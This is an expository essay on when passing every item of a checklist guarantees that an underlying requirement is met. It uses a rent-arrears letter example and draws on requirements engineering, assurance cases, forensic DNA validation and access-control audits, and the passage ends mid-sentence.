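# Soundness Claims for Rule Decompositions: When Passing Every Check Shows That a Requirement Is Met

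## What a soundness claim says

Many rules describe a meaning or a purpose, such as the rule that a letter must be clear or that a contract term must be fair. No simple procedure decides whether a given letter or term meets such a rule. Organisations therefore replace the rule with a list of narrower conditions, each easy enough to check. This replacement depends on the assumption, often unwritten, that meeting every condition guarantees meeting the rule. Logicians and software engineers call this kind of guarantee soundness, so the assumption is a soundness claim.

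Housing law has rules of this kind. Scottish landlords have a statutory duty to give tenants "clear information" about outstanding rent, according to the Scottish Government's repossession guidance, *Housing (Scotland) Act 2001 and 2010*. For England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Pre-Action Protocol for Possession Claims by Social Landlords* calls for rent statements "in a comprehensible format". Whether information is clear depends on what a tenant will understand, which nobody can check just by looking at the page, as they could with a date.

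Suppose a landlord requires every rent-arrears letter to make clear to the tenant what is owed and by when. Call this requirement R. Asking every tenant what they understood would take too long, so a manager writes down three conditions instead.

- C1: the letter states the balance on the tenant's rent ledger.
- C2: the letter gives a calendar date at least 14 days ahead.
- C3: the letter's reading-age score, an estimate of the school age a reader needs, is below a set limit.

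R is the semantic requirement, the original rule stated in terms of meaning. C1, C2 and C3 are its component conditions. These conditions and the instruction that all three must hold make up the decomposition of R.

### The formula, and two letters that break it

For a decomposition into n conditions, the soundness claim is:

**for every x in scope, if C1(x) and ... and Cn(x), then R(x).**

Here x is a single case, which in the example is a letter. The scope is the set of cases the claim covers, perhaps every arrears letter the landlord sends in English to a tenant with one tenancy. The words "for every" make the claim much stronger than the observation that letters with these three properties are usually clear. A single case in scope that meets all the component conditions but not the requirement would refute it.

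Such a letter is easy to write. The ledger shows a balance of £640, and the first paragraph tells the tenant in short, plain sentences to pay £640 by 30 April, five weeks away. A line further down, pasted from last quarter's letter, gives the balance as £910. C1 holds because the letter states the ledger balance, and C2 and C3 hold too. But the tenant can't tell which sum to pay, so R fails. The soundness claim is therefore false, even if thousands of other letters meet R.

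Completeness is the converse claim that every case in scope that meets the requirement also satisfies all the component conditions. The manager's list is not complete either. The letter "You owe £640. Please pay it by the last Friday of March" is clear, since anyone with a calendar can find the day. But it fails C2 because it contains no calendar date, so a member of staff has to rewrite it unnecessarily.

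Philosophers usually put the same two ideas in terms of sufficient and necessary conditions. A decomposition is sound when its conditions are jointly sufficient for R, and complete when each of them is necessary for R. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives a list of conditions for being a square (four straight sides of equal length, equal angles and so on) that is both sound and complete. He then turns to a textbook by Thomas White, which claimed that five conditions were jointly sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman: the machine works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape is in order and has music on it, and the listener operates the controls correctly. Swartz's students objected that the listener might be deaf or might not be wearing the earphones, or that the tape might be at the end of its reel. Each case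 is a counterexample to White's claim, and Swartz saw no practical limit to how many more conditions one could add. The square is an easy case because geometry defines the word, but nobody has defined "clear letter" in that way.

Real rules often give only one of the two directions. Under the *Scottish Secure Tenancies (Proceedings for Possession) (Pre-Action Requirements) Order 2012*, a landlord giving clear information "must include" a description of the rent and a breakdown of the amount due. That wording makes the items necessary without establishing that they are sufficient. A landlord who checks that every item is included and concludes that the information was clear has added their own soundness claim.

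A natural fix for the letter with two balances is to add a fourth condition, that no other sum appears as a balance. Adding a condition can only shrink the set of letters that pass, so it never makes a sound decomposition unsound. But the decomposition may no longer be complete, because a clear letter that shows last month's balance, a payment and the new balance would now fail.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) study this ordering by strength in computer security, where language models translate English rules into logical formulas. One of their rules is that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A weak reading requires any valid credentials, a stronger one requires certificates from both sides of the connection, and an even stronger one also requires a signed token authorising payments. Under a card-industry standard that requires proof of payment-specific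 authorisation, only the reading with the token is sufficient. Valid credentials of some kind are necessary, but a company that required only those would let violations through. When Acar and Goldweber picked the formula that most of a model's attempts agreed on, they got this kind of unsafe choice in a quarter of 20 cases that experts had judged.

### Conditions and the checks that report on them

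C2 is a property that a letter has or lacks. A component check is the procedure, mechanical or judged, that reports whether the letter has it, and the report can be wrong. For example, a script that looks for a number followed by the name of a month would accept "31 April". No such day exists, so the letter lacks C2 even though it passed the check.

Crossing the outcome of the checks with the truth about the requirement gives four combinations.

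| | The letter is clear (R met) | The letter is unclear (R not met) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes every check** | correct pass | false pass, such as the letter with two balances |
| **Fails at least one check** | false alarm, such as "the last Friday of March" | correct failure, such as a letter that names no sum |

A false pass is a case that passes every check although the requirement is not met. The letter with two balances and the letter with "31 April" are both false passes, for different reasons. With two balances, every check gave the correct result but the conditions were too weak, so the letter is a counterexample and the soundness claim is false. The "31 April" letter actually fails C2, but the script passed it. This does not disprove the soundness claim and shows only that the script needs fixing. Someone who finds a false pass has to work out which of these happened before deciding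 what to fix.

In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027) split a long database query written by a language model into small blocks, each with its own sub-question, and ask a person to judge the blocks one at a time. They prove that if every block is correct, the whole query answers the user's question, provided that the blocks recombine into exactly the original query and the sub-questions fit together, with the last one being the user's own. Such a proof cannot show whether people judge the blocks correctly, so they tested this on 20 students. Participants caught 91% of the errors when they judged blocks, against 36% when they judged whole queries. Where the proof's conditions hold, an error is missed only if someone accepts a faulty block.

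The opposite problem, accurate checks joined by a bad decomposition, gets less attention. Subtasks can each be complete and still rest on incompatible assumptions. *Eureka* (2026), a design for coordinating AI agents on scientific work, rules out the two problems with separate assumptions. The first is that the checker for each smallest task never certifies wrong work. The second is that correct subtasks, plus a passed check on how they merge, yield a correct whole. *Eureka* describes the second as one of the easiest conditions for engineers to leave out.

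A record of passes guarantees even less than accurate checks do. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove what they call soundness of "done" for a system that supervises AI agents, which means that no task counts as finished unless the log holds a verdict from an independent check. They note that this shows that a verdict exists, but not whether the work deserved it.

In systems engineering, the same implication applies at several levels. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) distinguishes the criteria that engineers test, the requirements, the needs of the people who want the system, and those people's goals. Meeting each level has to be enough to meet the next. The arrears letter also has higher levels, since the landlord presumably wants clear letters so that tenants will pay or ask for help. A sound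 decomposition of R guarantees that a letter passing every check is clear, but not that the tenant will pay or ask for help.

### Other uses of the word "sound"

In a logic class, soundness is a property of arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a sound argument as one that is valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and whose premises are in fact true. Both uses of the word apply when someone argues about a particular letter: this letter satisfies C1, C2 and C3; every letter in scope that satisfies them is clear; this letter is in scope; so this letter is clear. The argument is valid by its form, and the soundness claim is its second premise. Even if that claim is true, the argument is unsound if another premise is false, for instance when the letter's date is 31 April.

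Mathematical logicians also call a whole proof system sound when everything provable in it is valid. This is closer to the sense needed here, where passing every condition corresponds to being provable.

Program analysis, the automatic inspection of software for faults, causes more confusion because its specialists use "sound" in seemingly opposite ways. In *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026) collected 30 reports of possible soundness bugs in the official compiler for the programming language Rust, meaning cases where the compiler accepts a program it should have rejected. Soundness here means missing no violation. In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) built a logic in which a language model that reports a bug must also prove the bug is real. They call the logic sound because no false alarm can be proved in it, and complete because every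 incorrect execution has a proof. A missed fault would therefore count as unsoundness for Sim and colleagues but as incompleteness for Moine and colleagues.

The two usages agree when soundness is applied to the claim that users take the tool to be making. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis defines an analysis as sound if its claim implies the truth. A verifier's claim is that a program has no errors, so a sound verifier misses no errors. A bug detector's claim is that a particular error is real, so a sound detector raises no false alarms. He notes that a sound verifier is therefore a complete bug finder.

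Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, illustrates this with dead code, the parts of a program that can never run. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that some live code is dead. If programmers use the analyser only for style advice, the report is a false alarm and the analyser is incomplete. If a compiler uses it to decide which code to delete, the same mistake removes code the program needs, and the analyser is unsound. Meyer would drop the terms "false positive" and "false negative" in this setting, because which is which depends on whether one is looking for good cases or bad ones.

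The meaning of soundness for the manager's list of conditions also depends on how the list is used. A housing officer who uses it to release letters takes a pass to mean that the letter is clear. A tenants' adviser might use the same list to complain about letters, taking a failure to mean that the letter is unclear. For the adviser, soundness means never complaining about a clear letter, which for the officer is completeness. "Our checks are sound" is therefore ambiguous until the claim is spelled out, for example as "whatever satisfies all the conditions meets the requirement."

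### Soundness that costs nothing

Suppose another department adds to the landlord's list the condition that the letter gives no date more than seven days ahead. C2 requires a date at least 14 days ahead. No letter can satisfy both conditions, so no letter can be a counterexample, and the soundness claim is true. This trivial kind of soundness is useless, because no letter ever goes out.

The logic allows such a list, though nobody would adopt one on purpose. Meyer observes that a bank can stop all card fraud by refusing every transaction. Acar and Goldweber note that the formula "False" is always safe to enforce because it rejects everything. They want a search that finds nothing better to report failure rather than return "False". Kannan and Salado make the same point about contradictory needs, which technically entail every goal but in practice support none. An empty scope has the same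 effect as impossible conditions, because a claim that covers no letters has no counterexamples.

Evaluators who want to reward soundness must therefore also require some usefulness. NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, which the US standards agency wrote for a comparison of program analysers, counts a tool as sound if every definite finding it makes, "buggy" or "not buggy", is correct. One incorrect finding normally disqualifies the tool. The tool must also reach findings on at least 60% of the buggy places, or of the non-buggy places, in at least one test case with ten or more places to judge. This requirement excludes a tool that avoids mistakes by reporting nothing.

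Between the trivial case and the perfect one, a sound set of conditions generally rejects some acceptable cases, partly because of limits on what the conditions can observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a work on when AI systems may rely on evidence, states that a sound guard can accept every acceptable case only if its observations separate the cases that call for different decisions. Suppose two tenants receive arrears letters with the same wording. One has had no other post from the landlord, and the other received a different figure yesterday. The wording may be clear to the first tenant and baffling to the second. Conditions that cover only the wording treat the letters alike, so a sound set has to reject both.

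How much incompleteness people will tolerate is a practical matter. Meyer thinks missed violations are generally worse than false alarms, but warns that programmers abandon a tool if its useful reports are hard to find among irrelevant ones. Housing officers would probably abandon a checklist that kept making them rewrite clear letters. Smaragdakis describes a sound analysis for Java programs that gives an answer only where it can guarantee one. It did so for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs, and whether that is useful depends on what happens to the rest.

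### What can back the claim

People back nontrivial soundness claims in three very different ways. A proof derives the requirement from the component conditions and stated domain assumptions, which are the facts about the world that the step relies on. An attestation is a signed statement by an accountable professional that, in their judgement, the claim is true within a stated scope. Unrefuted testing is a record of searches that have found no counterexample.

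## What makes the implication hold

C1, C2 and C3 alone are not enough to prove the landlord's soundness claim, because they describe marks on a page, while R is about what a tenant understands. The proof also needs premises about ledgers, tenants and reading. These premises are domain assumptions, and the manager's list contains none of them.

### The satisfaction argument

Software engineers worked out the form of such a proof in the 1990s. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) treats a requirement as a condition on the environment, the part of the world around a new machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, connected requirements and specifications the same year.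 Zave states its lesson strongly, saying that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the connection as a formula:

**D, S ⊢ R**

S is the specification, D is what people know or assume about the environment, and ⊢ means that the requirement R can be derived from the two. In their example, S requires that a traffic light never show green in two crossing directions at once, and R is that crossing traffic does not collide. S alone does not give R, because a driver can run a red light. R follows if we also assume that drivers obey the law and cars work properly, though only, as they admit, "in a hand-wavy way". The argument still depends on the power staying on.

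For a checklist, the component conditions take the place of S and the domain assumptions take the place of D. With assumptions A1 to Am, a proof can establish this:

**for every x in scope, if A1(x) and ... and Am(x), and C1(x) and ... and Cn(x), then R(x).**

The shorter soundness claim, which mentions only the conditions, follows if the assumptions are true of every case in scope.

Engineers call an entailment of this kind a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates it with an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake releases whenever the motor speeds up. The controller has no direct access to either event. It reads a motor variable, which a sensor sets, and writes a brake variable. Its specification is "if the motor variable is 'up', set the brake variable to 'off'". The argument assumes that the motor variable is "up" exactly when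 the motor is speeding up, and that the brake variable is "off" exactly when the handbrake is released. Replacing each variable's value in the specification with the physical event it stands for gives the requirement.

This proof uses only half of each assumption. The variable must read "up" whenever the motor speeds up, but the proof still holds if the sensor sometimes reads "up" when the motor hasn't sped up. The other half matters for a higher goal, that the handbrake releases only when the driver wants to start. Van Lamsweerde also requires the premises to be consistent with each other, because contradictory assumptions would entail any requirement, just as impossible conditions do.

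Building such arguments from the top down is called goal refinement. An engineer replaces a goal with subgoals and assumptions that together entail it, and repeats this until each subgoal is something a single person or device can achieve. Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues catalogue recurring replacements as patterns, which they prove correct once and then reuse. In one pattern, the engineer replaces a condition that the machine cannot observe with one that it can, and adds the premise that whenever either condition holds, so does the other. Nobody in the housing office can observe a tenant's understanding, so in C3 the manager substituted a reading-age score, but without adding a premise that links the two.

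### The premises behind the arrears letter

One can find the assumptions behind the manager's list by looking for letters that meet C1, C2 and C3 but are still unclear, and writing down what would rule each one out.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A1: the ledger balance is the sum the tenant owes | The tenant paid £200 last week and nobody has entered it |
| A2: the letter presents that balance as the sum owed, and no other balance appears | One paragraph says £640 and another says £910 |
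| A3: the letter presents the date as the deadline for paying, and no other deadline appears | The only date in the letter is that of a home visit |
| A4: the tenant reads the language of the letter | The tenant reads Polish but not English |
| A5: anyone who reads the language can follow a letter that scores below the limit | The words are short and common, but their order is hopeless |
| A6: nothing else from the landlord contradicts the letter | Yesterday's post gave a different figure |

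The derivation is now valid. By C1, A1 and A2, the letter presents exactly one sum as owed, and that sum is correct. By C2 and A3, it presents exactly one deadline. By C3, A4 and A5, the tenant can understand the letter, and by A6 the tenant has no conflicting information. So the letter makes clear to the tenant what is owed and by when, which is R.

Writing out the proof also shows that it never uses the words "at least 14 days ahead" in C2. Two weeks' notice may be fair to tenants, but it does not make a letter clearer.

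Seater, Jackson and Gheyi, in *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames*, describe a way to build such a proof backwards from the requirement. At each step the analyst writes down one assumption, which they call a breadcrumb, and rephrases the requirement in terms closer to what the machine controls. The step is allowed only if:

**(breadcrumb and new requirement) ⇒ prior requirement.**

In the landlord's case, "the letter states what the tenant owes" becomes "the letter states the ledger balance", with A1 as the breadcrumb. Each breadcrumb must concern a single part of the world, so that one expert can vouch for it. The rent accounts manager could vouch for A1, but someone who knows about literacy would have to vouch for A5. When requirements are written in a formal language, Seater and colleagues use a program to check the implications, but only for cases up to a chosen size. Nobody has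 a formal language for clear letters, so the landlord has to check these steps by reading them.

Godfrey and colleagues list three faults that could make the derivation fail: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers assume too little about the environment. Adding an assumption looks like the easiest repair, so it is the most tempting, but it helps only if the assumption is true.

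The manager can remove or weaken some assumptions. A2 and A3 are about the letter itself, so the manager can turn them into component conditions and check them, although banning second balances reduces completeness. The manager can move A4 into the scope by limiting the claim to tenants who have said that they read English, which leaves the smaller assumption that they answered truthfully. Godfrey and colleagues suggest weighing how likely each assumption is to fail, and how much harm that would do, before working to remove it. They give the example of steel walls that rise out of the road when the light is red, which would remove the need to assume that drivers obey the law but would still need electricity.

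Van Lamsweerde distinguishes two kinds of assumption. An expectation, such as "staff enter every payment on the day it arrives", is about how people should behave, and a manager can enforce it with a procedure. A domain hypothesis, such as A5, is about how things are, and the manager can only find out whether it is true.

Six assumptions may not be enough, since the tenant might be blind, or the printer might have run out of ink halfway down the page. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such gaps in a system that checks the work of AI agents. One language model proposes checks that should jointly imply a claim, and a second model attacks the list. It may describe a situation in which every check holds but the claim is false, which shows that a condition is missing. It may also describe one in which the claim is true but a check fails, which shows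 that a condition is too strict. The system then repairs the list, and if an attack is still unresolved after a fixed number of rounds, the claim stays unverified. If the second model finds no problem, it may just have failed to think of the right situation.

### Deductive and inductive steps

Safety engineers face the same problem when they write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for use. The argument is a tree in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls a step deductive if the subclaims entail the parent claim, and inductive if they strongly support it without ensuring it. Many steps in current practice are inductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby want them to be deductive wherever possible.

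One of their examples concerns a claim that a test process is sound. It rests on three subclaims:

- the test oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is sound;
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software under test is the software that people will actually use.

These subclaims make the parent claim plausible, but something else might still have gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side-claim that the subclaims cover every threat to the soundness of the process, which makes the step deductive. The side-claim needs its own evidence, much as engineers need a hazard analysis before they can claim to have found every hazard.

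In the arrears letter, A1 to A6 are the side-claims. Without them, the step from C1, C2 and C3 to R is inductive.

When a step goes through a list, such as a list of components or hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence for two side-claims. The list must be complete, and the claim must distribute over its items, so that if it is true of each item, it is true of the whole. Clarity does not distribute over sentences, since every sentence in the letter with two balances is clear but the letter as a whole is not.

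A second example comes from AI safety, where some developers use assurance cases, known as safety cases, to argue that their most advanced models are safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Its three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. All three could be true and the claim still false, if a week passed between one activity and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim, which they call a warrant clause, that the activities follow one another without delay.

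They then describe the step as logically valid because it joins the subclaims with "and" and applies modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Strictly, that rule needs an "if ... then" premise, and the warrant clause is not one. The step also relies on the premise that the three activities take no more than seven days in total. This may be simple addition, but the argument should still include it.

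### Whether a side-claim only moves the doubt

A sceptic could object that this only moves the uncertainty from one claim to another. Any inductive step becomes deductive if one adds the side-claim "if these subclaims are true, the parent is true". The argument is then valid, but a reader has as much reason to doubt its conclusion as before. In the safety case, uncertainty about the seven days has become uncertainty about delays.

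Defenders of side-claims largely accept this. Barrett and colleagues say that whether the inference is plausible in practice depends on whether anyone has a credible objection to the warrant clause. Bloomfield and Rushby even suggest that engineers add a placeholder side-claim to unfinished arguments, reading "something missing here" and with no evidence behind it. They reply that a deductive step leaves doubts with "nowhere to hide". Once the words "without delay" are written down, a reviewer can ask what happens at weekends or who has to sign the shutdown order.

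Seater and colleagues report an experience that supports this reply. They were trying to build a safety argument for the software of a proton therapy centre in Boston. The engineers there did not volunteer enough information, and the team had no time to describe the whole system. Constructing the argument brought out specific assumptions, and the team could then ask the engineers whether each was reasonable. The team calls this a big improvement on its earlier attempts. This is one team's account of its own method, but it shows how an explicit assumption can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true.

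The reply works only when the side-claim is more specific than the step it supports. A4 is specific enough because it states a fact about a tenant that an officer can look up or ask about. A manager who writes "These three conditions are enough" has only restated the soundness claim, which gives the officer no such fact to check.

Explicit side-claims also make an argument look weaker when confidence in it is calculated. For a deductive step with independent premises, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each premise. Barrett and colleagues did this for a fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every component. If the landlord is 99% sure of each of C1, C2 and C3 for a given letter, multiplying gives 97%. Including the six assumptions at 99% each lowers this to 91%. The lower figure is a fairer estimate, because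 the doubts about the assumptions existed before anyone wrote them down. The exact values are not very reliable, and Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby use them mainly to compare arguments.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a different rule for steps that are not deductive: the doubt about the parent is at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims. This looks like a mistake, because someone could be certain of every subclaim in an inductive step, making the sum zero, and still doubt the parent. In a deductive step, the parent can be false only if some premise is false, so the rule is safe there even if the premises are not independent.

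### Sound steps over several levels

Large requirements rarely break down into checkable conditions in one step. The landlord might divide C1 into conditions on the letter template and the rent database, and then divide those again. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give exact conditions under which repeated division is safe. A set of subgoals refines a goal if the subgoals together imply it. An assurance case is supported if every goal with no subgoals has adequate evidence and every division of a goal into subgoals is a refinement. They prove that the top goal of a supported case is true, assuming that adequate evidence for a goal establishes that goal.

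The proof is by induction on height. A goal with no subgoals has height 0, and any other goal has a height one greater than that of its highest subgoal.

1. Every goal of height 0 is true, because adequate evidence establishes it.
2. Suppose that every goal of height k or less is true. A goal of height k + 1 has only subgoals of height k or less, so they are all true. They imply the goal, so it is true as well.
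3. The tree is finite, so repeating step 2 eventually reaches the top.

If every step in a decomposition is sound, the whole decomposition is sound, however many steps it has. Kannan and Salado prove a similar result for engineering tests, but they assume that each criterion is equivalent to its sub-criteria taken together. Soundness requires only that the sub-criteria together imply the criterion. The converse implication preserves completeness.

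A single unsound step breaks the proof. Suppose the landlord replaces C1, "the letter states the balance on the tenant's rent ledger", with two conditions, that the template has a field for the balance and that the ledger held a balance on the day of printing. Both can be true while the printing software fills the field from last week's copy of the ledger. C1 may then be false, so passing every check no longer shows that R is met, even if every other step is sound.

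The letter might still be clear and correct if the balance happened not to change during the week. An unsound step removes the guarantee but does not show that the top claim is false. Sun and colleagues build this distinction into their system, which never rates an intermediate claim higher than the weakest claim it depends on. The system does not treat a broken step in an agent's reasoning as enough to refute the final result, which it checks separately against the task.

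An engineer can prove a claim about every member of a set by cases, dividing the set into groups and proving the claim for each group. Murphy and colleagues prove that this is valid as long as the groups together cover the whole set, even if they overlap. A landlord who proves the soundness claim for sole tenants and again for joint tenants has not proved it for every arrears letter, because former tenants can owe rent too.

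### Checking how the parts join

Suppose two officers share the work on a letter about rent arrears and court costs. One makes sure the tenant can tell which sums they owe, and the other makes sure the tenant can tell when payments are due. The finished letter lists £640 for rent and £150 for costs, and a separate paragraph says that payments are due on 30 April and 31 May. Both officers have done their part, but the tenant can't tell which sum to pay by which date, so the letter fails R.

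*Eureka*, the design for coordinating AI agents, guards against this with merge checks, which test whether the parts are consistent, fit each other and share the same assumptions. For the letter, the merge check could be that each sum stands next to its own date. If every join has a strong enough merge check and the checkers at the bottom are sound, the induction over levels works as before. But the proof assumes that the merge checks are strong enough, and someone still has to show this for each join.

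Zhang and colleagues' proof for database queries depends on the sub-questions fitting together. One of their queries computes the yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where "small" means less than 20% of the average quantity for that part. One block computes the threshold for a part, and a later block selects the orders below it. Suppose the first block's sub-question were to find 20% of the average quantity over all parts, while the later block's instructions described its input as the threshold for each part. Both blocks could answer their own sub-questions correctly, but the whole query would be wrong.

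Two of their conditions spell out the fit between blocks, and the first excludes this case:

- The description that a block has of its input must match the sub-question that the supplying block had to answer.
- Any rule about the data that a block relies on must follow from the rules of the database or from the requirements of the blocks that feed it.

A block counts as correct if it gives the right output when its inputs are as described, so each judgement relies on others. This is not circular, because the blocks form a graph without loops. The argument starts with the blocks that read only the stored tables, then moves to the blocks that read those, and so on. It would fail if there were a loop. For example, one officer might approve the sum in a letter because it matches a note on the tenant's file, while the officer who wrote the note had copied the sum from a draft of the letter. *Eureka*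 therefore treats a loop as a single unit that needs its own acceptance check.

The most thorough way to check a join is to check the assembled whole. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that breaks a theorem into smaller goals and proves each one in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The system then inserts these proofs into the proof of the original theorem and runs Lean on the result. This last check fails if the join is faulty, even if every piece is correct. The landlord can't do this because no program can check a whole letter for clarity, which is why C1, C2 and C3 are needed.

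The induction also assumes that every part is correct, and in practice people know only that each part is probably correct. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how quickly small error rates build up when a problem is divided again and again. If each problem splits into b smaller ones, each smallest problem is solved correctly with probability p, and each join is correct with probability ρ, then the probability r(d) of a correct result after d levels of splitting is:

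**r(d) = ρ · r(d − 1)^b, with r(0) = p.**

Splitting a problem in two at each of five levels gives 32 smallest problems and 31 joins. If each is 99% reliable, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the whole is correct only 53% of the time. With seven levels, the figure is 8%. Checking every problem and join as the work proceeds can make the result much more reliable. If each of the 63 problems and joins in the five-level case has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error after checking, the chance of a wrong result is at most 0.63%.

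## How a case can pass every check and still fail

Few organisations write out a proof for their checklists, so they usually learn that a decomposition is unsound when someone finds a false pass. False passes have a handful of structural causes, and knowing the cause helps because the repairs differ. The table shows how each cause could arise with the landlord's letters.

| Cause | How it could arise with arrears letters |
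|---|---|
| A condition is missing | No condition bans a second balance, so a letter that gives both £640 and £910 passes |
| The transcription drops an exception or a limit on scope | The staff manual says "at least 14 days ahead, unless a court has set a date". The checklist omits the second half, and a letter contradicts a court order |
| Conditions hold singly but conflict together | One condition calls for the whole balance and another for this month's instalment. The letter demands both, and the tenant can't tell which to pay |
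| A measurable stand-in replaces the real property | The words are short and common, so the reading-age score is low, but their order is hopeless |
| The check examines nothing | The condition "every sum in the letter matches the ledger" holds for a letter with no sums in it |
| The party under scrutiny supplies the answer | A script compares the letter's balance with a figure that the letter's own author typed in |
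| The requirement concerns a whole collection | Every letter is clear, but two tenants with the same debt get different deadlines |

### A missing condition

American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that may contain DNA from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the sample, such as that the suspect contributed DNA to it or that an unknown person did instead. Laboratories must validate the program before using it in criminal cases. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for this validation, ASB 018, in 2020. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

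In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined whether a validation study can meet every requirement of ASB 018 and still miss the standard's aims. They treated each action after the word "shall" as a separate requirement, and chose the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. They then reviewed more than 280 pages of reports from four laboratories that had validated five versions of the program STRmix. In every report, they found a passage that could count as meeting each requirement. All five studies therefore passed every item but fell short of the standard's aims.

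One reason was a missing condition. According to the standard's factsheet, validation should establish the range of DNA profiles on which a laboratory can use the program effectively, but no requirement makes the laboratory state that range. None of the five studies used the program's observed errors to restrict the kinds of sample it may analyse. In the Maryland State Police's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the report concluded that the program had performed "as expected". In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the sample lay outside the laboratory's validated range. A defendant has little basis for that objection if the laboratory never set a range.

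The standard also defines validation as testing against "predetermined specifications", but does not require anyone to write them. The reports instead used words such as "high" and "close", so it was unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

Jin and colleagues had to infer the standard's aims from its text and factsheet, and an accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses on such software. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it, so the analysis does not show that laboratories exploit the standard. But Jin and colleagues do show that the wording allows a study to comply without meeting the aims, which is enough to refute the soundness claim under the permissive reading.

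### Scope and exceptions lost in transcription

Sometimes the source text states the missing condition, but the person who writes the checklist leaves it out. A study of computer access rules measured how often this happens.

In attribute-based access control, each rule grants access according to attributes such as a person's department and the type of document. Some newer designs let a machine-learning model decide on requests but add a small trusted program, called a shield, that refuses every request on a "hard-deny" list, whatever the model proposes. Engineers can prove that the shield enforces the list without showing that the list is right.

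Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested lists of this kind. Each clause on a list carries a soundness claim:

**for every request x, if the clause covers x, then the policy denies x.**

The implication is "if the clause fires, the policy denies the request". A counterexample is a request that the policy grants but the shield refuses, so the error is a wrongful denial and gives nobody unauthorized access.

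The clauses also combine differently from the landlord's conditions. A letter must meet all of C1, C2 and C3, so adding a condition can't make the landlord's list unsound. But the shield needs only one clause to refuse a request, so each added clause can lead to more wrongful denials.

The audit covered five public policies. One of its authors read only the prose description of each policy, not the formal rules, and wrote a clause for every sentence that seemed to prohibit something. A program then compared each clause with every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy.

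Some clauses misread the prose, for example by taking "The author of an item can read it" to mean that nobody else can. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati counted such clauses separately, because they show only that the writer made a bad inference. The main result concerns sentences that state a restriction, such as "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices". The author transcribed 23 of these faithfully, and 16 of the resulting clauses were unsound. Three language models then did the same task without seeing the rules or the author's clauses, and 63 of their 109 clauses were unsound.

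| Writer | Unsound clauses | Rightful requests refused, E-Document policy | Rightful requests refused, Workforce policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 16 of 23 | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70% | 78% |

The last two columns show what would happen if a company installed each writer's whole list without checking it. An employee who was wrongly refused could not tell that refusal from a correct one. With the unsound clauses removed, the lists refuse no rightful requests.

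The invoice sentence shows how faithful transcription goes wrong. It comes from a section about one bank, and another rule in that section lets auditors read invoices. The word "only" applied to a small part of the policy, but the policy grants a request if any of its rules does. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced 137,454 counterexamples back to the rules that granted them. In 97% of cases, these were rules other than the one behind the clause, and in 86%, all the granting rules were in other subsections.

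Limiting each clause to the organisation whose section it came from fixed only 11 of 79 unsound clauses. It worked for a sentence reserving stock refill notifications for one company's provisioning group, because the only conflict was with another company's rule. But most of the restrictions applied only within a subsection, and the data had no attribute that marked subsections.

Only two of the five policies contain explicit restrictions, and the other three list only permissions. The audit therefore covers two documents and four writers, which is too few to estimate how common the fault is elsewhere. It also assumes that the formal rules are correct. If an organisation did want only the sales department to see invoices, the clause would be right and the auditors' rule would be wrong.

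Rules with exceptions to their exceptions are another source of transcription errors. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on such rules, including an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in all cases.

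A person therefore satisfies this part of the law if:

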